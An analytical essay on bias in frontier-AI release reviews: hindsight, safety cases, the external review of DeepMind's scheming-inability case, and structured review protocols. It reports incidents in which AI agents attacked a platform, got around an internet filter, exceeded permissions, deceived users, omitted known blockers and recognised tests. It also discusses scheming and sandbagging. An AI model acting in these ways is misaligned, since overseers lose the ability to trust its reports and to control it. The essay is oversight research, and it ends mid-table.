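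There were other reasons to hold the model back, since another accident at that time would have been unusually damaging to the company. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, and that training of its most advanced models was on hold after another agent got around an internet filter. It also reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due later that week.

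OpenAI faced competitive pressure to release the model. Anthropic launched a new model on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so its customers already had a recent model. OpenAI may also have spent relatively little on the newer one. A commentary called *GPT-6 Astra* noted in September that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could do most of the training for such a model within a week. OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further for later versions, so it did not lose the whole investment. Managers in the escalation experiments had much less to salvage when they stopped.

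Reviewers can also be biased towards caution. After a summer of incidents, OpenAI's staff may have expected bad behaviour and interpreted ambiguous results as further examples of it. They may also have been right to expect it, because the incidents were evidence about how closely related models behave. The press reports do not give the rates at which GPT-6.1 deceived users or exceeded its permissions, so outsiders cannot tell how clear the results were.

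### The model OpenAI released instead

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

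In September, Jain had given two reasons for not releasing GPT-6.1, one of which was the way it communicated with users about its work. The new model had a similar weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", which appears to refer to this.

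GPT-6.2 may have omitted obstacles much less often than GPT-6.1 misrepresented its work. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November what it had rejected in September because a second cancellation would have been harder to bear. Comparing both models' scores on the same test, against a limit set before either result came in, could distinguish these explanations. But Jain described the standard only in words, and without figures for GPT-6.1 there is no way to tell whether it changed.

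The reassuring results are also in some doubt because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the same score deserves less trust than before. thezvi therefore interprets the similar scores as a sign of decline. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses, strengthened its safeguards and released the model, as a reasonable reviewer might also have done.

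### Hindsight

Hindsight bias affects anyone who studies failures. Once people know how a decision turned out, the evidence that pointed to that outcome tends to look stronger than it did at the time. After the rollback of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that its testers had been "hinting at something important". Before the launch, some testers had told OpenAI only that the model felt slightly off, and the company could not know which of its doubts would matter.

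Judging whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers requires knowing how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it doesn't say in its account what testers thought of the others. Their unease in April was no reason to delay if they were uneasy about every new model, but it should have counted for a great deal if they had never complained before.

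Hindsight can also make a poor decision look good. METR was reassured about Opus 4.6 partly because months had passed without a disaster. That is evidence about whether the model was dangerous, but much weaker evidence about whether 16 survey answers were enough to justify releasing it. Suppose a company releases a model when its review should have led it to estimate a 10% chance of serious harm, above its cut-off of 5%. Nine times out of ten, no serious harm follows and the decision seems to have been right.

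### Which decisions leave a record

The public cases are also unrepresentative. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o review in detail because users had noticed a failure, and it had no similar reason to explain updates that went well. A company can also drop a model without outsiders ever knowing it existed, and it gains some credit for caution if it announces the decision.

Studying only failures can make a warning sign look useful when it isn't. Suppose a company makes 100 launches and eight go badly. Investigators study those eight and find that testers had been uneasy before four of them. To tell whether unease predicts trouble, they would also need to know how often testers were uneasy before the other 92 launches, which nobody investigated.

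| | Testers were uneasy before 20 of the 100 launches | Testers were uneasy before 50 of the 100 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Failures when testers were uneasy | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Failures when testers were not uneasy | 4 of 80 (5%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

The eight investigations would read the same whether launches were four times as likely to fail when testers were uneasy, as in the left-hand column, or equally likely to fail whether or not testers were uneasy, as in the right-hand column.

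These records also don't include what the decision-makers believed before they saw the evidence. OpenAI wrote that it had expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle", but it wrote this after the rollback. The Anthropic survey comes closest, because the company kept people's first answers as well as their later ones, which let outsiders ask why the answers had changed. But the people surveyed did not make the decision, and the executives who made it have published no estimates of their own. Without such estimates, an outsider cannot tell whether a reviewer discounted bad news or weighed it correctly but had good reasons to be confident from the start.

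## Safety cases and what their outside reviewers found

A safety case gives outsiders more to examine than most release records, because the company has to write down its reasoning as well as its results. International standards recommend safety cases for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Critics worry that the format encourages confirmation bias, since the author sets out to show that the system is safe. The usual remedy is to have other people look for reasons the case might be wrong. In 2026 a team of outside reviewers examined a safety case from Google DeepMind in this way.

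### From claims to evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example whose main claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack.

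The author keeps dividing claims until each is narrow enough to test. Evidence for the first narrower claim might come from an experiment in which some people attempt a break-in with the model's help and others without it. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels. Here, it is that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, so a system that poses neither risk poses no cyber risk.

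A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For instance, the people in the experiment may have been too unskilled to use the model well. A defeater can also apply to the argument itself. As worded, neither of the narrower claims covers a system that carries out a conventional attack by itself rather than by helping a human attacker, so the main claim would not follow from them even if the experiment were flawless.

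This example is an inability argument, a claim that the system is not capable of the harm. A control argument is a claim that safeguards would prevent the harm even though the system is capable of it. A trustworthiness argument is a claim that the system could do the harm but can be trusted not to.

In each kind, the author starts from a conclusion and looks for evidence to support it. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it is close to the definition of confirmation bias. In the cyber case, the author will run the break-in experiment because a claim depends on it, but has no similar reason to look for an attack that falls between the two claims. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

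### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no system for putting out fires. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case virtually worthless as a safety tool.

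The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems still left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. One of the hazards that nobody had properly dealt with destroyed the aircraft.

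Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but the aircraft had grown old and the air force had been using it much more heavily since the late 1990s. It had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and no one had been alarmed. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes military safety cases of the time as self-fulfilling prophecies, whose writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe.

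Bias was only one of the problems he found. The work was rushed, and BAE Systems had not involved the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod, very few of whom knew that the safety case existed. People with no prior opinion of the aircraft might have missed the same hazard under those conditions. But anyone who read the safety case in 2005 could have counted the open hazards, so this warning sign did not depend on hindsight, unlike the testers' unease about GPT-4o, which partly did.

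Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014). He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where work remains. An author who follows this advice has to list the risks first, so the reader can at least check the list.

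### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. Andrew Rae reported on a mailing list for safety engineers that she has also suggested the bias spreads to the regulator, who adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them.

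In the same exchange, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs in the United States, many of whom work for the manufacturers, don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a problem. A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), restates Leveson's claim to mean that people are more likely to approve an unsafe system on the basis of a safety case than under rules that require specific precautions and have someone tick them off. In a reply in the same thread, the writer says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and reports seeing no systematic bias among the assessors.

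These are the impressions of experienced people, and neither side offers a count of wrong approvals. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some of the criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost, so a regulator who abandoned safety cases would have no proven alternative. Haddon-Cave criticises safety cases but still calls them invaluable.

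### Looking for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues recommend a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The person writing the safety case first argues that the system is safe. She and others then search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and she answers each one by changing the system, adding evidence or narrowing the claim. Finally, she estimates how much doubt remains and judges whether it is acceptable.

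The search depends on people whose explicit goal is to find flaws, and Barrett and colleagues want some of them to come from outside the company. This goes further than asking authors to consider the opposite, because a challenger's job is to keep looking for flaws when an author asking herself how she might be wrong might stop after one weak answer.

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the remaining doubt in a seven-component fragment of the cyber case. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. They calculated this both by multiplying the seven probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent, and by adding the seven doubts of 0.7% to get a total doubt of 4.9%. The lower rows of the table apply the same methods to less certain components.

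| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall confidence, by multiplying | Overall confidence, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 97% | 81% | 79% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |

A small bias in each component therefore adds up. Suppose the evidence supports 97% confidence in each component, but the author believes in the system and puts each at 99.3%. She will report about 5% doubt overall when she should report about 20%, and a reviewer who checked her estimates one at a time might not object to any of them.

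The calculation is less severe if a company has several separate arguments for the same claim. With two independent arguments that each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 4%. But arguments about the same model often share an assumption, such as that the model behaved normally during testing, so they can fail together.

It is unclear how much to trust these numbers. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques gives trustworthy results in practice, because their proponents usually offer a plausible example instead of an experiment. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts so that others could reproduce their estimates, but the models could share a bias and repeat it every time. The team concluded that estimating confidence is hard but that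 the attempt can improve the safety case.

They also advise companies to use pictures instead of text to show executives the level of confidence. Kelly had warned that complex, colourful diagrams of an argument can dazzle people into overconfidence. A simple picture of where the doubt lies might avoid this, but a chart of a large safety case may impress an executive mainly by its size.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

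In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that Google DeepMind had published the year before. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They came from the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, City St George's in London and SaferAI, and knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and testing. For some, it was their first safety case. Bloomfield took part, so one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0 was also testing its usefulness.

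Google DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm in this way because a misaligned model would need two abilities to do so, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The two abilities are stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning the model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

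The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined what the case covered, checked its logic, built their own model of the system and worked out how it might cause harm. They also weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment. Google DeepMind explained the intent of its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on the reviewers' draft.

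Many of the gaps concerned what the company was claiming. The case never defines "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. OpenAI's framework requires losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, so readers could disagree about whether the same incident was severe. The case also leaves unclear whether it covers only the model or also the tools, memory and software around it. It is meant for "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The diagram's main claim, that the model cannot cause severe harm at all, is also stronger than the claims in the text. The abstract calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of it, and the body mostly discusses harm through scheming.

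The first premise rested partly on the idea that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled its support for this idea "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

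CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents refute the idea as worded, but because they were accidents, someone could still argue that ordinary oversight stops most deliberate sabotage, which is closer to what Google DeepMind had in mind. The company would then have to state that narrower claim and find evidence for it.

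For the second premise, the reviewers used likelihood-ratio reasoning to weigh the test results, but gave no numbers because the estimates would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The case also did not rule out sandbagging. The two reviewers who did this work found the process useful for thinking through the evidence, but did not find its outputs useful.

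Google DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters (reasons the safety case might fail) but maintained that the case would still hold for the near future. It did not estimate how much risk these defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The flaws in the safety case do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. If it was research, some of the gaps are much less serious. The reviewers praised the company for publishing a clear argument and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

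The elaborate method may also have added less than one would expect from three months of work. Many of the doubts were already on the reviewers' lists after the first reading, when they could see that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience in AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more problems at that stage. When the team returned to the lists at the end, it found a few significant doubts that the structured work had never developed, including one about the assumption that a model either can or cannot scheme, with nothing in between. A company with a week for a review might do well to start by asking several experienced people to read the case separately.

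### Judging before reading the developer's view

The reviewers advise other reviewers to estimate the remaining risk themselves before they read the developer's estimate, and to decide which parts of the case are weakest before the developer tells them. They also advise each team member to make these judgments alone before the group discusses them. Judging information in advance reduced distortion in Russo's experiments. A protocol that fixes the order of the review could make these steps compulsory.

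Developers would have to hand over their own assessment of the safety case's weaknesses in a separate file. Otherwise reviewers will tend to examine the weaknesses the developer has pointed out, which may be real but are also the ones the developer is ready to answer.

The reviewers could not test this advice properly. Google DeepMind had published no estimate of the remaining risk and no ranking of the case's weak points, so the reviewers had nothing to compare with their own. They had also read the company's list of defeaters at the beginning, and one of their counter-cases builds on it. Testing the advice would mean planting known flaws in a safety case, giving it to two groups of reviewers, and showing only one group the developer's assessment first. The test should also include a sound case, to count how often each group rejects it.

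The reviewers guarded against the authors' bias by trying to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. This should reveal more flaws, but reviewers who want to find flaws may also exaggerate them. The executive who receives the safety case and the review still has to weigh an argument for safety against an argument for danger, neither of which was meant to be neutral.

### What a document cannot explain

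Readers can identify a safety case's omissions and weak inferences from the document itself. Anyone can look for a definition of severe harm or check whether a cited paper supports a claim, and a second reader can repeat the check. But something missing from the document may exist inside the company. The reviewers repeatedly noted that they did not know whether Google DeepMind had an unpublished risk assessment or model of the system.

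The document gives even less evidence of why its authors left something out. Google DeepMind's researchers may have been so sure the model was harmless that they stopped looking for counterexamples. They may equally have run out of time, kept material confidential or thought a research paper did not need it. The omission would look the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. Outside challengers might help with bias, for example, but if the researchers ran out of time, a later deadline would help more.

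The direction of the mistakes would help distinguish bias from carelessness, because careless authors should sometimes understate their evidence, while authors biased towards judging a system safe should nearly always overstate it. Reviewers who look only for reasons to doubt a case will find overstatements whatever their cause, so they would also have to look for places where the authors could have claimed more.

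A record of the doubts that came up while the authors were writing would help even more. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt, or defeater, based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. The card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how the company will deal with it, and whether it is still open. Authors who dismiss a defeater must give their reasons. A later reviewer could then tell whether the authors had considered and rejected a doubt or never thought of it.

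In one example from Gohar and colleagues, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case was based on the assumption that more sensors would make detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make their errors worse. Filling in the card revealed this assumption. Gohar and colleagues also found that some defeaters in published work amounted to "Unless it doesn't work," which is too vague to use.

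Their main examples were a drone and a molecular device, and they have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors fill in cards for minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. The length of the form could also discourage objections, as the required corrections did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A tester who feels that a model is slightly off may not say so if she has to complete six sections first. A company could let anyone open a card with one sentence and require the team that wrote the safety case to fill in the rest.

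### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers show what they understand before they approve a system. A well-argued safety case offers little protection if the executive who approves it has not understood it. Writing a safety case used to be a sign that at least its writers understood the system, but the paper argues that this is less certain now that companies work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent case.

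Under their proposal, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement covering the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. She has to show that she can explain each of these, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise her view of it. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters.

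The statement includes a place to record "felt unease", which the proposal treats as a possible sign of an unidentified defeater. OpenAI's reviewers had no obvious place to record their testers' unease about GPT-4o.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products, and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests of understanding for both, and writing down what someone would need to understand led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is not known whether they would distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has memorised its summary.

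The statement is a small safety case, whose main claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to decide. An executive with a launch date in mind therefore has the same reason to argue towards a conclusion as whoever wrote the original case. Her predictions would be the hardest part to fake, because if she had to predict the results of a safety test before seeing them, others could compare her predictions with the results. The company would also have a record of what she believed beforehand, and the release decisions of 2025 and 2026 lacked such a record.

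### A safety case for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a training run continues, which would apply these methods to continuation decisions. The people writing the documentation would be doing so while a costly run was on hold pending their answer, so they would face pressure to escalate their commitment as well as the usual bias of someone arguing that a system is safe.

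Reviewers would also have little time. The review of Google DeepMind's case took three months, and the case covered only the model's immediate successors within four months. A model in training changes continuously, and its developers are trying to make it more capable. The reviewers made a related criticism, that Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that its case relied on Gemini not having.

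They recommend that a safety case specify which observations would invalidate it. For a training run, the case could specify a test score or a type of behaviour at which it lapses and the run stops until someone writes a new case. If its authors set this condition before the run began and could not change it later, it would be much like the predetermined rule that helped in Boulding and colleagues' experiment.

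## How a fixed-order protocol with mandatory variables works

Advice such as "judge the evidence before you read the developer's view" is easy to ignore unless a company builds it into its procedure. One way to do so is a structured protocol with mandatory variables, which are questions that every review must answer and score before anyone can make a decision. Two such protocols are well developed. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019, MIT Sloan Management Review) describes the Mediating Assessments Protocol, designed for business decisions. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) describes the current form of a protocol from forensic science. Both set a fixed order, for different reasons. Neither has a fixed rule for turning scores into a decision, although the choice of rule can determine whether a system is released.

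### The parts of a protocol

A full protocol has six parts, and a company can adopt some of them without the others.

| Part | What reviewers have to do | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Variables chosen in advance | Agree on the questions before seeing any results | Dropping a question once the answer turns out badly |
| Compulsory answers | Score every question | Skipping a question because nobody ran the test or everyone assumes the answer |
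| Fixed order | Take questions and evidence in a set sequence | Letting one piece of evidence colour the reading of the next |
| Independent scoring | Score each question on its own evidence, without seeing colleagues' scores | Letting one good result raise every score, or copying a colleague |
| Delayed overall judgement | Say nothing about the verdict until all the scores are in | Leaning towards a verdict early and reading the remaining evidence to fit it |
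| Preset decision rule | Apply a rule written before the results came in | Moving the bar after seeing where the system falls |

Even when the variables are chosen in advance, reviewers can change how much weight they give each one. Participants in the valve experiment knew from the start that market share mattered most, but they gave it less weight when the news about it was bad. A decision rule, unlike a list of questions, would have prevented that.

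Compulsory answers can produce misleading scores if the form accepts only numbers. A reviewer with no evidence on a question will probably enter something near the middle of the scale, and nobody will be able to distinguish her 5 from one based on weeks of testing. The form should therefore allow "not known", and the decision rule should say how to treat that answer. If "not known" blocks a release, the developers have a good reason to run the missing test.

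Scores have to be independent between questions and between reviewers. When scores on different questions are not independent, reviewers count some evidence more than once. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, gives an example from criminal cases. A DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness picked out the suspect may be more likely to find the suspect's DNA in an unclear sample. The court then counts the eyewitness's testimony twice, once directly and once through the DNA finding. Similarly, a release reviewer who lets one impressive test result raise her scores on three questions counts that result three times.

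Averaging independent scores reduces noise, the random variation in judgement. Kahneman and colleagues cite checks in which professionals who were supposed to be interchangeable often differed by 50% or more. Suppose five reviewers score a system, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If they score separately, their average has an error of about 0.7 points. If they talk first and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of about 1.2 points, and the company loses much of the benefit of asking five people. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share, such as an unfounded belief that the model is safe.

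### From the army interview to the boardroom

While serving in the Israeli army in 1956, Kahneman noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits poorly predicted how they would perform. He replaced those ratings with separate scores for six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought, and what people then called "masculine pride". A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than intuitive ratings from unstructured interviews. Interviewers' intuitive ratings were also useful if they made them after scoring the traits, and combining these ratings with the scores gave the best predictions.

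Kahneman and his co-authors conclude that intuition is much more accurate when people delay it until the end of a structured process. The army results are consistent with this. But the new interview also made interviewers consider the same six traits in every recruit, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

The Mediating Assessments Protocol applies the same idea to decisions such as buying a company. Executives, like interviewers, form an impression that is tidier than the facts, form it early, and change it slowly. They may also give weight to things that should not count, as when an interviewer credits a tall man with leadership. For an acquisition, the protocol has five steps:

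1. The decision-maker chooses a handful of assessments that are critical to the decision, such as the extra revenue to expect or the quality of the other company's managers.
2. A deal team investigates and writes a chapter on each. It ends every chapter with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favours or opposes the deal, ignoring the other chapters and the importance of the topic.
3. The board takes the chapters in sequence. Members consider, first individually and then as a group, whether to accept the team's rating or change it.
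4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has been through every chapter. The exception is a deal-breaker, such as evidence of accounting fraud, which can end the discussion at any point.
5. The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the deal as a whole and votes.

The protocol starts with the questions whose answers could settle the decision on their own. For example, a company considering a new technology should ask whether the technology will work before asking what it will cost.

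A release board would do better to reverse the third step, so that members write down their own ratings before they see the team's.

Companies that often make the same kind of decision, as AI developers now do, can standardise further. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that replaced words with numbers after finding that people could read "strong" as praise or as doubt, depending on the impression they already had. It also scores a start-up's founders by comparing them with dozens it has met before. In its meetings, nobody may summarise why an investment is attractive until the committee has reviewed every rating.

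Safety reviewers need to be careful when comparing a model with past cases. An investor wants the best founders available, but a model can be safer than all its predecessors and still be too dangerous to release. Reviewers would therefore also need a scale with fixed descriptions. For example, a score below 5 could mean that the agent exceeded its permissions in a way that could have caused harm.

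The article advises against giving the ratings explicit weights. Executives dislike weights because they make decisions mechanical, and a fixed formula cannot allow for how one criterion may affect another. The board therefore decides by discussion and vote, without a preset rule. In a comment under the article, a reader who had worked on large British government contracts wrote that European procurement rules had obliged him to set explicit weights. Senior people complained that a formula devalued their expertise, but he thought the approach worked.

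### Unmasking evidence in the right order

After the Madrid train bombing, senior FBI examiners said they were 100% certain that a fingerprint from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it was not his. An official review found that confirmation bias had played a part. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes how the bias could have arisen. A computer search had already picked out Mayfield's print as similar, and the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone. They also knew that he was on a watch list. The colleagues who checked the identification knew what the first examiner had concluded.

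Comparing fingerprints side by side can lead to circular reasoning, because an examiner who has just seen a feature in the suspect's clear print may then see it in a smudged one from the crime scene. Under an earlier remedy, sequential unmasking, she analyses and documents the crime-scene print before she sees the suspect's. She can then revise her notes as often as she likes, provided she records the changes.

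In *Letter to the Editor- Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) find this too permissive. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, the examiner also records how confident she is in each first judgement. If she later wants to change one she had been sure of, another examiner might have to review it blind, or the laboratory might forbid the change. They also suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

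A release review could easily borrow the confidence rule. Suppose a reviewer scores a containment test at 3 and writes that she is certain. If she raises the score to 7 after hearing the developers' explanation, a second reviewer who has not heard it would score the same test. The developers may well have pointed out something she missed, so the second reviewer could consider their technical point without knowing whose score it would change.

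Linear sequential unmasking was designed for comparing patterns, as in fingerprints or handwriting. The expanded version (LSU-E) covers any expert judgement and uses three criteria to decide when an expert should see each piece of information:

- Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes her towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs and feelings of whoever reads it.
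- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

The expert starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. On a worksheet by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, a case manager or analyst rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on these three criteria, with low numbers for information that should come early. The table below shows Quigley-McBride and colleagues' own ratings, which they made mostly with fingerprints and similar evidence in mind. The last column gives rough equivalents in a release review.

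| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Equivalent in a release review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | Raw logs of what the model did in a test |
| Computer's ranked list of possible matches | 4 | 4 | 3 | An AI system's ranking of which logs look suspicious |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | A colleague's verdict on the same logs |
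| Knowing that someone's case depends on the result | 5 | 1 | 5 | Knowing that a launch date depends on the result |

A laboratory may set a cut-off above which information never reaches the analyst. Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not propose one, because cases and fields differ so much. The worksheet also has no formula for items that do well on one criterion and badly on another. Dror advises keeping biasing information if it is very relevant, and considering withholding it if it is only slightly relevant and extremely biasing.

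A laboratory can use the computer's ranked list without letting the ranking bias the initial comparison. One analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates. A second compares the prints in that order, records her conclusion, and only then sees the ranking. If she then changes her conclusion, she must justify the change in writing. Reviewers who use an AI system to sort test logs could do the same, reading a shuffled batch before they learn which logs the system marked harmless.

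This requires someone who sees everything and decides what to pass on. That person can be biased too, so it would be safer to rate the types of information before testing starts, when no one knows which result will be inconvenient.

### Two uses of order

The Mediating Assessments Protocol mainly sets the order of questions. The board takes decisive questions first, so that it doesn't spend time on the details of a deal that fraud has already ruled out. It then follows the order of the report and reaches its overall verdict last. LSU-E sets the order in which an expert sees information, so that what she sees early doesn't distort how she interprets later information.

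The Mediating Assessments Protocol and LSU-E can conflict over what reviewers should consider first. Suppose an AI agent broke into another company's computers during testing. A board using the Mediating Assessments Protocol might discuss the break-in first as a possible deal-breaker. If it then continued the review, everyone would read the remaining logs with the break-in in mind. Under LSU-E, the reviewers would read the ordinary logs first, but they might spend weeks on a model that was never going to be released. A company with enough staff could avoid the conflict by having one team consider the break-in while another team, unaware of it, scored the logs.

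Luan, Schooler and Tan (2019), in *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, propose that instead of delaying their overall judgement, people make an estimate after the first piece of evidence and adjust it after each further piece, because combining everything at the end is difficult. They tested this with jewellers pricing diamonds and car salespeople judging fuel economy. Those tasks have numerical answers, and the participants had no obvious reason to prefer one number over another. People in a release review usually do have a preference, and Russo's experiments suggest that each early estimate would then distort how they read the next result.

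### An invented release review

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI agent that writes and runs code for business customers. Reviewers score six questions from 0 to 10, where 10 means the evidence strongly supports a safe release. The company chose the questions and their order before testing began.

| Place | Variable | Reason for its place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test quality: would the tests have found dangerous behaviour if there was any? | Reviewers judge the methods before a result can make them like or dislike the tests | 9 |
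| 2 | Dangerous abilities: how far is the agent from the company's danger thresholds? | Test scores leave the least room for interpretation | 9 |
| 3 | Respect for limits: did the agent stay within its permissions? | Logs need more interpretation than test scores | 8 |
| 4 | Honest reporting: do the agent's reports match what it did? | Reviewers should read the logs before the agent's own account of them | 8 |
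| 5 | Safeguards: would filters and monitoring catch misuse and accidents? | Reviewers who knew that the safeguards were strong might excuse bad behaviour | 9 |
| 6 | Recovery: could the company quickly stop the agent if it did harm after release? | The answer depends on the launch plan, which reveals the customers, the dates and the money at stake | 3 |

Recovery scores 3 because large customers will run the agent inside their own systems for days at a time, and the company would need their help to shut it down.

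This order mostly follows LSU-E. If the company considered recovery decisive, the Mediating Assessments Protocol would put it first, and reviewers would find the problem before answering the other five questions. They would also learn the launch date at the start. Under this protocol too, a separate team could score recovery on its own.

### Combining the scores

The six scores add up to 46, an average of 7.7. Whether the company releases the agent depends on the rule it has chosen.

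| Decision rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The average must be at least 7 | 7.7 | Release |
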